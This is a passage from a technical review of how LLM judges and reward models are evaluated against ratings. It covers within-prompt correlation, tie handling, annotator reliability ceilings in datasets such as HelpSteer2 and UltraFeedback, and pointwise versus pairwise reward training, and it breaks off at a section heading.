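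Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public sample from the earlier pipeline, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the source of labels. Over 480 responses, the correlation between scores and labels was 0.39 and R-squared was −0.026. R-squared was lower than the squared correlation of 0.15 mostly because the judge's scores were higher on average than the labels (0.84 versus 0.75). The judge still ordered 73.6 percent of untied pairs correctly. Sood concludes from this that judges are better at comparing responses than at measuring them.

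That figure doesn't show that the judge can choose between responses to the same prompt. The 480 responses all came from one system, which answered each prompt once, so every pair compared answers to different prompts. The sample has only 49 labelled pairs of responses to the same prompt. The judge rated 23 of these as ties and got 22 of the other 26 right, but 18 of the 26 included a response from a system instructed to be unhelpful. It got four of the remaining eight right, no better than guessing, but eight pairs are too few to show whether it can do better.

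### Other judges and other labels

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

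For every judge, the within-prompt correlation was within about six points of recovery, as the normal model predicts, while the global correlation overstated recovery by 11 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 did far better than the other judges, but if GPT-5 wrote the labels, some of its agreement with them may reflect similarities between the two closely related models.

The within-prompt correlation doesn't always predict recovery accurately. In a trial with 24 prompts, where one model generated all four responses, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but recovery was only 2.2 percent. Chance alone could explain this, because with so few prompts the uncertainty is about 32 points either way. This estimate comes from scaling up the main test's interval by the square root of the ratio of sample sizes.

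Another test used labels that did not come from a language model. It covered 512 mathematics problems from the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, each with 32 responses marked correct or incorrect. Only 30 percent of the variance in these labels lay between problems. The global correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, a smaller gap than in the main test, and recovery was 30 percent. The guarantee is much stronger for labels like these because 70 percent of the variance lies within prompts. A total R-squared of 0.5 would guarantee a within-prompt R-squared of at least 0.29.

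The 81 percent in the main test is therefore a property of that dataset. Three of its four candidates came from the same 70B model, so their quality probably differed little under most prompts, and a more varied set of candidates would raise the within-prompt share. The evidence is also narrow, because one author analysed one set of candidates, with some smaller checks. The decomposition is algebra and doesn't depend on this evidence, but any estimate of how often real test sets have such a large between-prompt share does.

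### Ties and direct comparisons

Two thirds of pairs were tied, but ties for first place were even more common, occurring on 99 percent of prompts in a sample of 500. The judge could rule out some weak responses, but the final choice among the tied responses was random.

Having only about twenty score levels explains little of this. In Landesberg's simulation with a fixed amount of noise, a judge recovered 57.6 percent with continuous scores, 54.9 percent with scores rounded to twenty levels, and 40.8 percent with five levels. Rounding to twenty levels lost less than three percentage points, though the paper presents the result as confirmation that twenty levels are a serious bottleneck. A more likely cause is that judges give almost all responses one of a few scores. In Sood's sample, 61 percent of the scores were exactly 0.85.

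Asking the judge to compare two responses directly can reveal preferences even when it scores them equally. When Landesberg had the judge do this on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and accuracy with ties counted as half rose from 60.5 to 80.6 percent. Recovery for a choice between two responses rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. The judge chose a side in almost all of the 3,662 pairs that had equal scores but different labels, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time, so it had information about quality that its scores didn't express.

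With four candidates, the results conflict. Combining the available comparisons into a ranking raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 percent on 3,741 prompts, but almost none of those prompts had all six possible comparisons. In a stricter test where the judge compared every pair, recovery was lower than with single scores. It was 12.3 percent instead of 26.2 percent for GPT-4.1-mini over 100 prompts, and 68.6 percent instead of 79.8 percent for GPT-5 over 40 prompts. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. The samples in the stricter test are small enough for chance to matter, so they mainly show that the gain with two candidates may not carry over to four.

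### Calibration can raise the correlation alone

A common remedy for poor scores is calibration, which fits a function from scores to reference labels on a small labelled sample. Landesberg fitted an increasing curve for each of the five judges. On average, the global correlation rose by 23 percent of its original value, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. An increasing curve corrects the distances between scores but does not fix a wrong order.

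Calibration can change the order if it uses something besides the score. Adding response length raised the global correlation by 38 percent and recovery by 2.6 points, but lowered accuracy on untied pairs by 3.7 points. Landesberg attributes the gain in recovery to broken ties, and the loss of accuracy to length breaking them without regard to quality. Breaking ties doesn't fully explain the gain, because the original procedure already broke them at random, and replacing one arbitrary rule with another would leave average recovery unchanged. A simpler possibility is that length predicts quality slightly better than chance. Using it would then improve selection but lower measured accuracy, which would now include many hard pairs that were previously tied.

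### When the same systems answer every prompt

In many evaluations, a fixed set of systems answers every prompt. A system here is a language model together with its instructions and settings. We can then split the within-prompt deviation again:

hₓⱼ = μ + aₓ + bⱼ + cₓⱼ

The system effect bⱼ is how much better or worse system j does than average over all prompts. The interaction cₓⱼ is whatever remains, such as the extra score a generally mediocre system earns on chemistry prompts because it is good at chemistry. With one response per system and prompt, the interaction also includes random variation in the response and noise in the rating. If every system answers every prompt, total R-squared is a weighted average of the R-squared values for prompts, systems and interactions.

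A leaderboard ranks systems by their average over many prompts. The prompt effects add the same amount to every system's average and cancel, and the interactions average out, since their contribution to the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of prompts. What remains is the system effect. A choice between two responses to one prompt depends on

hₓ₁ − hₓ₂ = (b₁ − b₂) + (cₓ₁ − cₓ₂)

where nothing averages out.

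Suppose two systems differ by 0.02 on average, and the difference on individual prompts has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 5,000 prompts, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.003, so a leaderboard would almost certainly rank the systems correctly. On a single prompt, if the differences are normally distributed, the better system gives the better response only 54 percent of the time. A judge that had learned only which system is better would therefore produce a perfect leaderboard but pick the better response to a prompt only slightly more often than chance.

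The two papers on Chatbot Arena prompts show a similar contrast. Landesberg and Narayan ranked five systems by average judge score and ordered 91 percent of the pairs of systems correctly without calibration and 94 percent with it. The judge in the later paper ordered 67.6 percent of untied pairs correctly under single prompts. This comparison overstates the advantage of ranking systems by average score, because four of the ten system pairs include the deliberately unhelpful system, which the later figure leaves out.

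Averaging over prompts doesn't remove errors in the system effect. If a judge overrates one system's style, every prompt adds the same bias. Landesberg and Narayan propose checking for this by labelling 50 to 200 responses from each system and testing whether the average error of the calibrated scores is zero. Three systems passed. The unhelpful system's calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, though it still came last. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065, which would be enough to rank it above a slightly better competitor however many tasks the test included.

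Benchmark results also suggest that the interaction is much larger than the system effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated both for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Interactions between questions and systems contributed 10.5 percent of the variance of the average score, and systems contributed 6.7 percent. Averaging divides the interaction variance by the number of questions but does not change the system variance. For a single answer, the ratio of interaction variance to system variance is therefore about 1.6 times the number of questions. Part of the interaction variance is unavoidable because a single answer is either right or wrong.

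The distinction also matters when developers test a reward model for best-of-n. If one language model will generate all the candidates, there is no system effect, and the reward model can only use the interaction part to choose between them. Testing it on candidates from several systems can raise its score for recognising the strongest system, which won't help when all the candidates come from one model.

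### Estimating the parts from few responses

Two responses per prompt are enough to estimate the one-way split. Let h₁ and h₂ be the ratings of two randomly drawn responses to the same prompt. Then

within-prompt variance = average of (h₁ − h₂)² / 2

between-prompt variance = covariance of h₁ and h₂ over prompts

The covariance between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt estimates the between-prompt variance because the responses share only the prompt effect. Dividing this covariance by the sum of the between-prompt and within-prompt variances gives the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the ratings of two random responses to one prompt. It is also the between-prompt share of variance we would find with unlimited responses per prompt.

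The raw share B in a small sample is higher, because an average of a few responses varies even when the prompts don't differ. If ratings were pure noise, the averages of four responses would still contain about a quarter of the variance, and the averages of two about half. With many prompts and n responses to each,

B ≈ ICC + (1 − ICC) / n

where ICC is the intraclass correlation. If the 81 percent in the main test is a raw share from four candidates, the intraclass correlation is about 0.75. The guarantee for a given test set uses the raw share, because the split of R-squared is exact for the ratings at hand. Comparisons between datasets with different numbers of responses should use the intraclass correlation. The within-prompt correlation needs no such correction, because subtracting a sample average shrinks the variances and the covariance of the deviations by the same factor.

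How to divide a fixed number of ratings between more prompts and more responses per prompt depends on the aim. With 1,000 ratings, 500 prompts with two responses each provide 500 independent pieces of information about differences within prompts, while 250 prompts with four responses each provide 750. The second design measures within-prompt R-squared more precisely but covers half as many prompts.

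When prompts have unequal numbers of responses, or when systems form a second factor, simple averages are not enough. Messing fits a mixed-effects model by restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates all the variance components together. He treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population and the systems as fixed, since evaluators choose systems deliberately. He then uses components estimated from a small pilot study to predict how much precision more prompts or more judges would add. Separating a lasting interaction between system and prompt from chance variation in one response requires at least two responses from the same system to the same prompt.

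### Why to resample prompts

Responses to the same prompt share its prompt effect, so they aren't independent observations. Treating them as independent multiplies the apparent amount of data and makes confidence intervals too narrow. For an average rating, the true variance is larger than the naive one by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × ICC

With four responses per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.75, the factor is 3.25. The 20,000 ratings in the main test would give an average only as precise as one from about 6,200 independent ratings.

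Counting pairs overstates the amount of data even more, because each response appears in many pairs. The 480 responses in the public sample form 111,400 pairs of responses with different labels, and Sood warns against computing confidence intervals as if these pairs were independent.

The cluster bootstrap avoids both mistakes. It draws prompts at random with replacement until the new sample has as many prompts as the original, and keeps all the responses to each prompt together. It then recomputes the measure and repeats the process. Landesberg used 1,000 such samples and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of each interval. The method works for R-squared, pair accuracy and recovery.

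If the evaluation fits a calibration curve first, each new sample needs its own fit. Landesberg and Narayan compared intervals for a system's average quality that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Intervals that allowed for dependence within prompts but treated the fitted curve as exact contained it only 15 to 52 percent of the time. Refitting the curve in every sample and correcting for its average error raised this to between 93 and 99 percent.

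## How are scalar ratings collected and used, and how does their noise limit both measures?

Both measures compare a model's scores with ratings, but two people often rate the same response differently. Even a model whose scores matched the true quality of every response would therefore have an R-squared below 1 and a pair accuracy below 100 percent. The size of the shortfall depends on who rated the responses and how.

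### Three rating datasets

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had one language model write four responses to each of about 10,500 prompts. Around 200 trained annotators in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two describe style, since a longer or more complex response isn't necessarily better. Each response had one annotator, who rated it without comparing it with the other three. Rating n responses this way takes n judgements, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2.

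Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept the scale and the attributes but changed the procedure. They collected two responses per prompt from different sources and had each annotator score both in turn, so that a large difference in quality would produce a large difference in ratings. At least three annotators, from a pool of about 1,000, rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. They kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed prompts where even these differed by more than 2. Together with their contractor, they discarded about half of all annotations. The published rating is the average of the three kept ratings, rounded to a whole number.

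In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with GPT-4. For each of about 64,000 prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. GPT-4 read all four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A response's rating is the average of its four scores. In a separate step, GPT-4 read one response at a time, wrote a critique and gave a single overall score.

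| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Attributes | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Raters per response | 1 person | 3 to 5 people | GPT-4 |
| Rater sees the other responses | No | Yes | Yes, except for the overall score |
| Final rating | As given | Rounded average of the closest three | Average over attributes |

Showing responses together may make ratings more consistent. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same other data to each. On three of the four sets of human preferences used for testing, the two models' accuracies differed by about one percentage point or less. On the fourth, which was not a source of the added data, the model trained on averaged scores reached 65.2 percent accuracy and the other 62.0 percent. But the averaged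 scores also combined ratings of four separate attributes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of showing responses together.

Seeing both responses may also lead annotators to rate them relative to each other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that 24 to 26 percent of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings lies between prompts, but only about 2 percent in HelpSteer2's training data. They caution that the datasets also differ in their annotators and response sources. A model that predicted only each prompt's average rating would explain about a quarter of the variance in HelpSteer and almost none in HelpSteer2.

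### What each use assumes

Pointwise regression uses the rating as its target, and the HelpSteer2 reward models have one output per attribute. An error of one point adds the same loss anywhere on the scale, so regression assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. They may not be equal under the annotation guidelines, where a 4 means that the response is fully what the prompt asked for, a 3 that it has some room for improvement, and a 2 that it misses the overall goal in some way. The drop from 3 to 2 could easily matter more to a user than the drop from 4 to 3.

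Regression also assumes that a rating means the same under every prompt. Wang and colleagues list this as an advantage of HelpSteer2's regression models, because a response scored 4 is better than a response to another prompt scored 2, which isn't necessarily true of Bradley–Terry scores. This holds only to the extent that the ratings themselves are comparable across prompts. In the guidelines' examples, a correct full sentence in answer to a yes-or-no question gets a 3 for helpfulness because a bare "No" would have been enough. A list of eczema treatments that breaks off in the middle of a word also gets a 3. The two responses may meet their requests about equally well, but it's less clear that they are equally good examples for training a later model.

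Ratings can also supply preference pairs. Wang and colleagues built pairs from HelpSteer2 ratings for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. They treated the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the preferred one and dropped ties. Building pairs this way requires only that the ratings order the two responses correctly.

A margin uses the size of the gap as well. Cui and colleagues subtract it inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

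loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂ − m))))

where s₁ is the score of the preferred response and m is the rating gap, rescaled to at most 1. With m = 1, the preferred response needs a lead of 1 to bring the loss down to the level that a pair without a margin has at equal scores. If an annotator rates both responses a point too high, the gap doesn't change. Unequal steps on the scale do change it.

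Filtering by a threshold, such as keeping every response rated 3 or more, requires a 3 under one prompt to be better than a 2 under another, but the steps between ratings can be of any size.

| Use of the rating | Needs equal steps | Needs comparability across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Regression target | Yes | Yes |
| Source of preference pairs | No | No |
| Margin in a pairwise loss | Yes | Only for gaps |
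| Filtering threshold | No | Yes |
| Label for pair accuracy | No | No |
| Label for recovery | Yes | Only for gaps |
| Label for total R-squared | Yes | Yes |

Combining attribute ratings in a weighted sum also assumes that a point of one attribute, such as coherence, is worth a fixed number of points of another, such as correctness. For some of their experiments with HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues ranked responses by 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, with weights chosen for how well they separated good from bad responses on a benchmark. UltraFeedback uses a plain average, which weights the attributes equally.

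### Two responses rated 3

On a five-level scale, many different responses get the same rating, and averaging and rounding hide further differences. In HelpSteer2, ratings of 2, 3 and 3 average 2.67 and ratings of 3, 3 and 4 average 3.33, but both averages round to 3.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) published direct comparisons by the same annotators. After rating two responses, each annotator had to say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, unless they declared both responses invalid. The team averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. About 27 percent of the pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and in 45.5 percent of those the annotators still showed a consistent preference.

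Chance could account for a good part of that 45.5 percent. If three annotators see no difference and each picks "slightly better" for one side at random, all three agree a quarter of the time. Keeping the most similar answers out of four or five raises that rate. Even so, it seems safe to say that some equally rated responses really differ.

Unless two responses have the same helpfulness rating, the preferred one almost always has the higher rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted 6,667 preference pairs from the training data. The preferred response had the higher rating in 5,494 pairs, the same rating in 1,052 and a lower one in 121. This agreement is weak evidence that either the ratings or the preferences are accurate, because the same people gave both in one sitting.

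Turning ratings into pairs discards ties, the sizes of the gaps and how high the ratings were overall. HelpSteer2's roughly 10,160 training prompts gave 7,221 pairs, so 29 percent of the prompts dropped out. UltraFeedback lost a smaller share, keeping 340,025 of about 384,000 possible pairs, probably because an average of four scores can take 17 values instead of five, which makes ties less common.

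The remaining pairs all count equally, although a small gap in ratings is weaker evidence than a large one. If HelpSteer2's ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.27, and 73 percent of their variance reflects true quality (a figure explained below), the higher-rated response is actually better 82 percent of the time when the gap is one point and 99.7 percent of the time when it is three points.

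### The best a perfect model can do

Write a rating as h = t + ε. Here t is the average rating the response would get from an unlimited number of raters, and ε is the deviation of the actual rating from that average. If ε is independent of t, then Var(h) = Var(t) + Var(ε), and

reliability = Var(t) / Var(h)

A perfect model gives every response the score t. The covariance between its scores and the ratings is Var(t), so

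squared correlation = Var(t)² / (Var(t) × Var(h)) = reliability

R-squared has the same value, because the model's squared error is Var(ε). No model that sees only the prompt and the response can expect to do better, since nothing in them predicts ε. If t and ε are also normal, the arcsine formula gives the highest possible accuracy:

maximum pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π

Averaging k independent ratings of each response divides Var(ε) by k. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average therefore has reliability

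kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies it to people's ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. A single rating has a reliability of only 0.138, but the average of 7.4 ratings reaches 0.54. The paper's model has a correlation of 0.26 with these averages, or a squared correlation of 0.07, which looks less poor against a maximum of 0.54 than against 1.

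Noise also lowers both measures for imperfect models. A model's squared correlation with the ratings equals its squared correlation with true quality multiplied by the reliability of the ratings. At a reliability of 0.73, a model with a true squared correlation of 0.5 has an observed one of 0.365, and its accuracy falls from 75 to 71 percent. The arcsine formula still relates the two observed measures, because adding normal noise to the ratings leaves scores and ratings jointly normal.

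A model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. The correlation between two single ratings of the same response is ρ, while the correlation between a single rating and a perfect model's score is √ρ, which is higher. With ρ at 0.48, two raters order 66 percent of pairs the same way, but a perfect model agrees with either of them on 74 percent. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs as win, tie or loss. The students agreed with each other on 55 to 58 percent of pairs and with GPT-4 on 59 to 61 percent. GPT-4 could achieve this with no better judgement than the students if its ratings had less random error.

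*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which panels of five designers compare AI-generated designs, proposes two ceilings on accuracy based on the panels' votes. The first, 74.1 percent, is the average rate at which a single designer agrees with the panel's majority. The second, 76.7 percent, is the accuracy of a hypothetical model that is always right when the panel mostly agrees and guesses when the vote is close. The paper treats any accuracy above 78 percent as suspicious. But a model can do better than guessing on close votes. If 60 percent of all designers prefer one design, a model that picks it will match the majority in 60 percent of three-to-two votes.

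### Where 0.62 and 0.73 come from

For HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report a reliability of 0.73 for the average of three raters and 0.62 for one annotator against the others. These correspond to maximum accuracies of 83 and 79 percent. The two reliabilities come from different methods, so the four-point difference can't be taken as the gain from using three raters instead of one. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.62 for one rater would imply 0.83 for three, and 0.73 for three would imply 0.48 for one.

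| Estimate | Reliability, or maximum squared correlation | Maximum pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, implied by 0.73 for three | 0.48 | 74% |
| One annotator against the others | 0.62 | 79% |
| Average of three raters | 0.73 | 83% |
| One of the three raters kept | 0.78 | 84% |
| Average of three, implied by 0.62 for one | 0.83 | 86% |

Using three raters instead of one raises the maximum from 74 to 83 percent by the first method and from 79 to 86 percent by the second. The methods may differ partly because the correlation between one rater and the average of several others is higher than the reliability of a single rater. If that reliability is 0.48, the correlation should be about 0.56 with two others and 0.61 with four. If 0.62 is a correlation of this kind, 0.48 is the better estimate for one rater.

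The 0.78 is too high for a different reason. It describes the three raters whom the HelpSteer2 team kept because they agreed. Even if five people rated at random, the closest three would seem to agree quite well. Wang and colleagues report similar figures for HelpSteer2 using quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.465 in the first ratings to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the closest three ratings. It rose to 0.791 after they dropped the prompts with the largest remaining disagreements.

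Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that none of these figures describes the published label exactly, because that label is a rounded average of selected ratings. The estimate for three raters also ranges from 0.71 to 0.76 across parts of the dataset, so the maximum accuracy ranges from 82 to 84 percent.

HelpSteer had only one rater per response, so its reliability can't be estimated from its ratings, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use values from HelpSteer2 instead. The maximum accuracy within prompts is lower than the formula gives for the overall reliability ρ. If the noise is independent between responses, all of it falls within prompts, but only 74 percent of the total variance does. The reliability within prompts is therefore 1 − (1 − ρ)/0.74. If ρ is 0.48, the reliability within prompts is 0.30 and the maximum accuracy is 68 percent. If ρ is 0.62, the reliability is 0.49 and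 the maximum accuracy is 75 percent.

### Noise or disagreement?

Raters can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with carelessness. We can split a rating further:

rating = average quality + leniency of the rater + the rater's taste for this response + chance

Only the last term, chance, would change if the same person rated the same response again. Reliability estimates that compare different people count the last three terms together as noise. To separate chance from the other two, researchers would have to collect repeated ratings from the same people.

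Annotators can differ widely in leniency. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. The share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 percent across annotators. The annotators agreed more closely when they compared two items than when they rated each alone.

When the same person rates both responses to a prompt, as in HelpSteer2, their leniency cancels out in the difference between the two ratings. Leniency then lowers the maximum R-squared but not the maximum pair accuracy, so the 83 percent figure may be too low. When different people rate the responses, leniency lowers both maximums.

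Adding raters makes the average score more reliable but doesn't remove differences in taste. If 60 percent of people consistently prefer a short answer and 40 percent a long one, a single score per response can match the preferences of at most 60 percent of them. A model that also received information about the person could exceed the ceiling, because part of what the formula counts as noise would become predictable.

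*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tries to simulate the difference between consistent and random errors. It models annotators who misjudge the strength of preferences by moving labels one level up or down, and careless annotators by replacing labels with random values. However, it chooses the direction of each shift at random for every label, whereas a consistently lenient annotator would shift every label the same way. The first kind of error is therefore also random, only smaller.

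Removing annotators who disagree with others raises reliability, whether they were careless or had unusual tastes. HelpSteer2 removed annotators who consistently had low agreement with others, while acknowledging that disagreement can come from individual preferences. The remaining ratings are easier to predict but may represent a narrower range of views. GPT-4's ratings could be even more reliable but reflect preferences that few users share.

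### What happens when ties are dropped

When evaluators leave out pairs with equal human ratings, they remove many of the hardest cases, which can raise the accuracy ceiling considerably. Suppose that the average of three ratings is normally distributed with a reliability of 0.73, and that rounding it to whole numbers ties 27 percent of pairs, about as many as in HelpSteer2. A perfect model would order 83 percent of all pairs the same way as the unrounded averages do. It would match them on only 64 percent of the pairs that rounding ties, and on 89 percent of the rest. An accuracy of 86 percent on untied pairs would therefore not indicate an error, even though it exceeds the 83 percent ceiling for all pairs. If each tied pair counted as half correct, the perfect model's accuracy would be 79 percent.

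Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer, and the best one correctly ordered 76 percent of untied pairs on prompts held out from training. This exceeds both within-prompt ceilings calculated above, 68 and 75 percent, which apply to all pairs. Dropping ties can explain this, though the borrowed reliabilities may also be too low.

Dropping pairs on which annotators disagree has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues removed 10 percent of the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference because the annotators' answers were too far apart, and another 22 percent because the average was close to zero. Together with keeping only the three closest answers, this raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. In training data, this filtering removes labels that are probably unreliable. In a test set, it removes many of the close choices that a reward model faces in use, so accuracy will probably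 be higher than on random pairs of responses.

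## Does training on ratings give better rankings than training on comparisons?

Neither training on ratings nor training on comparisons gives better rankings in every case. A developer who has several rated responses to each prompt can train a reward model on the ratings or only on the differences between ratings for the same prompt. Using only the differences leaves out some of the information about quality in the ratings, but ratings also vary between prompts for reasons that don't help anyone choose between responses to the same prompt.

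### What each loss fits

As before, let eₓᵢ be the score of response i to prompt x minus its rating, and ēₓ the average error under that prompt. Pointwise regression minimises the average of eₓᵢ². Dividing this average by the variance of the ratings gives 1 − R². The variance of the training ratings is fixed, so the model with the smallest loss also has the highest total R-squared on the training data. The loss splits in the same way as R-squared:

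pointwise loss = average of ēₓ² + average of (eₓᵢ − ēₓ)²

A model can therefore lower its loss by predicting prompt averages better, by predicting differences between responses better, or both.

A squared pairwise loss compares the difference in scores, Δs, with the difference in ratings, Δh, for every pair of responses to the same prompt. With n responses per prompt,

difference loss = average of (Δs − Δh)² = 2n/(n − 1) × average of (eₓᵢ − ēₓ)²

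Errors in predicting prompt averages cancel, so minimising this loss maximises within-prompt R-squared on the training data. Total R-squared can still be very low, because the loss doesn't depend on how well the model predicts prompt averages. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't either, but it fits score differences to the log-odds of a preference instead of to rating differences, so it doesn't necessarily maximise within-prompt R-squared.

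If a model is flexible enough to predict both prompt averages and differences between responses, pointwise regression can fit both. Otherwise, improving one fit can worsen the other. For example, suppose a reward model predicts ratings from response length alone, using a weight and a constant. One prompt has a 100-word response rated 1 and a 200-word response rated 0. Another has a 500-word response rated 4 and a 600-word response rated 3. Pointwise regression gives a weight of +0.65 per hundred words, because the prompt with longer responses also has higher ratings. Its R-squared is 0.71, but it orders both pairs backwards. Minimising the difference loss gives a weight of −1 per hundred words, which orders both pairs correctly, but R-squared is −3.9 even with the best constant.

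A separate constant for each prompt would remove the conflict. Pointwise regression would then also give a weight of −1, with an R-squared of 1. A real reward model has to infer these constants from the prompt's text, even for prompts that were not in its training data.

### A reward with an arbitrary prompt term

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this conflict for rewards of the form

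true reward = f*(x, a) + b*(x)

where x is the prompt and a the response. The model can learn f*, but b* may be any function of the prompt, however complicated. It could reflect how hard the prompt is, or how strictly people judge answers on its subject. Lee and colleagues call pointwise regression on the observed rewards value regression, and regression on their differences under one prompt value-difference regression.

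They judge both methods by the centred prediction error, the mean squared error used to compute within-prompt R-squared, but measured against true rewards instead of noisy ratings. If the training data cover the responses that matter, a small centred error limits the regret, which is the reward lost by taking the highest-scoring response instead of the best one.

Suppose first that training picks one function from a finite list of candidates. Without constant factors other than the 2, the upper limits on the centred error are

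value regression: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/Nₓ + σ²/N] · L

value-difference regression: [F²/Nₓ + (σ² + F·R)/N] · L

Nₓ is the number of prompts, and N is the total number of ratings. F is the largest score that any candidate gives, R is the largest possible observed reward, and σ² is the noise variance. L is the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the accepted probability of failure.

The term ε is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate achieves against the true reward. If no candidate can represent the prompt term, ε stays positive however much data the developer collects. The limit for value-difference regression has no such term, because b* cancels from every difference. It also divides F·R by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, which makes this part eight times smaller with eight responses per prompt. The reduction matters if the prompt term makes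 observed rewards much larger than the scores. Both limits contain F²/Nₓ, since more responses to the same prompts can't replace new prompts.

These are only upper limits, so a larger one doesn't prove that a method performs worse. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a problem in which value regression keeps choosing worse responses on average, even with many prompts. On the same problem, the probability that value-difference regression chooses the best response approaches 1 as prompts are added.

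The analysis depends on the prompt term shifting all ratings for a prompt by the same amount. If people also used a narrower range of ratings for some prompts, the differences between ratings would change size and the prompt's effect wouldn't cancel. Lee and colleagues leave open how well their assumption describes rewards for language models.

### Why neither wins for all linear models

A linear model computes its score as a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response. Its limits for value regression again include several terms that come from the prompt term. If the model can represent the whole reward, those terms vanish, and what remains is

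value regression: σ²d/N + R²α₀²d/N²

value-difference regression: σ²d′/N + R²α′²d′/N²

Here d′ counts the directions in which features vary between responses to the same prompt, so it never exceeds d. A sharper analysis of value regression replaces d in its noise term with a number no larger than d′, so a d′ smaller than d is not a reason to prefer differences. α₀ measures how extreme the features of individual observations can be relative to typical ones, and α′ measures the same for feature differences within prompts. A large value means a few unusual observations determine some of the weights.

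Lee and colleagues give an example for each direction. In one, a single feature equals 2 for a small share of responses and 1 for all others. If that share is 1 percent, every rating still provides information about the weight, and α₀ is about 2. Only about 2 percent of pairs differ in the feature, and α′ is about 7. In the opposite example, one feature marks a rare kind of prompt and another varies freely between responses. If 1 percent of prompts are of the rare kind, α₀ is about 7. Taking differences removes the rare feature, which leaves α′ at 1.4.

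Contrasts might be rare in practice if, for example, a language model cites a source in nearly every answer about history and almost never in answers about cooking. Two answers to the same prompt would then rarely differ in whether they cite a source, so comparing them would give little information about how much raters value citations. Ratings from both subjects would give that information, as long as raters otherwise scored the subjects alike. If raters were stricter about history, pointwise regression would learn too low a value for citations.

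### What happens in simulation

Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off on simulated prompts with eight possible responses each. The true reward depended on one feature with two values. For each prompt, sampling favoured one value, not always the better one, and produced the other with probability δ. The root-mean-square size of the prompt term was β, and that of the remaining reward was 1. Each training set had 200 prompts with eight noisy ratings per prompt.

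The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of value-difference regression. Positive numbers favour differences.

| Chance of the rarer value, δ | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 0.10 | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.059 | +0.198 |
| 0.50 | −0.000 | +0.000 | +0.000 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

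Without a prompt term, value regression had lower regret in all eight simulated problems for every δ above 0, but its advantage was tiny except in the top row. Guessing would give a regret of about 0.84 in this design. An advantage of 0.004 is half a percent of that, whereas the largest advantage of value-difference regression is about 30 percent. In the top row, the training data never contain both values of the feature under one prompt, so differences contain no information about the feature and value-difference regression does no better than guessing.

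The amount of variation within prompts does not decide this. Two other features varied freely under every prompt throughout the simulation. When Lee and colleagues made the reward depend on one of them, with δ at 0.02 and no prompt term, both methods had a regret of only 0.0003.

### A test with language-model responses

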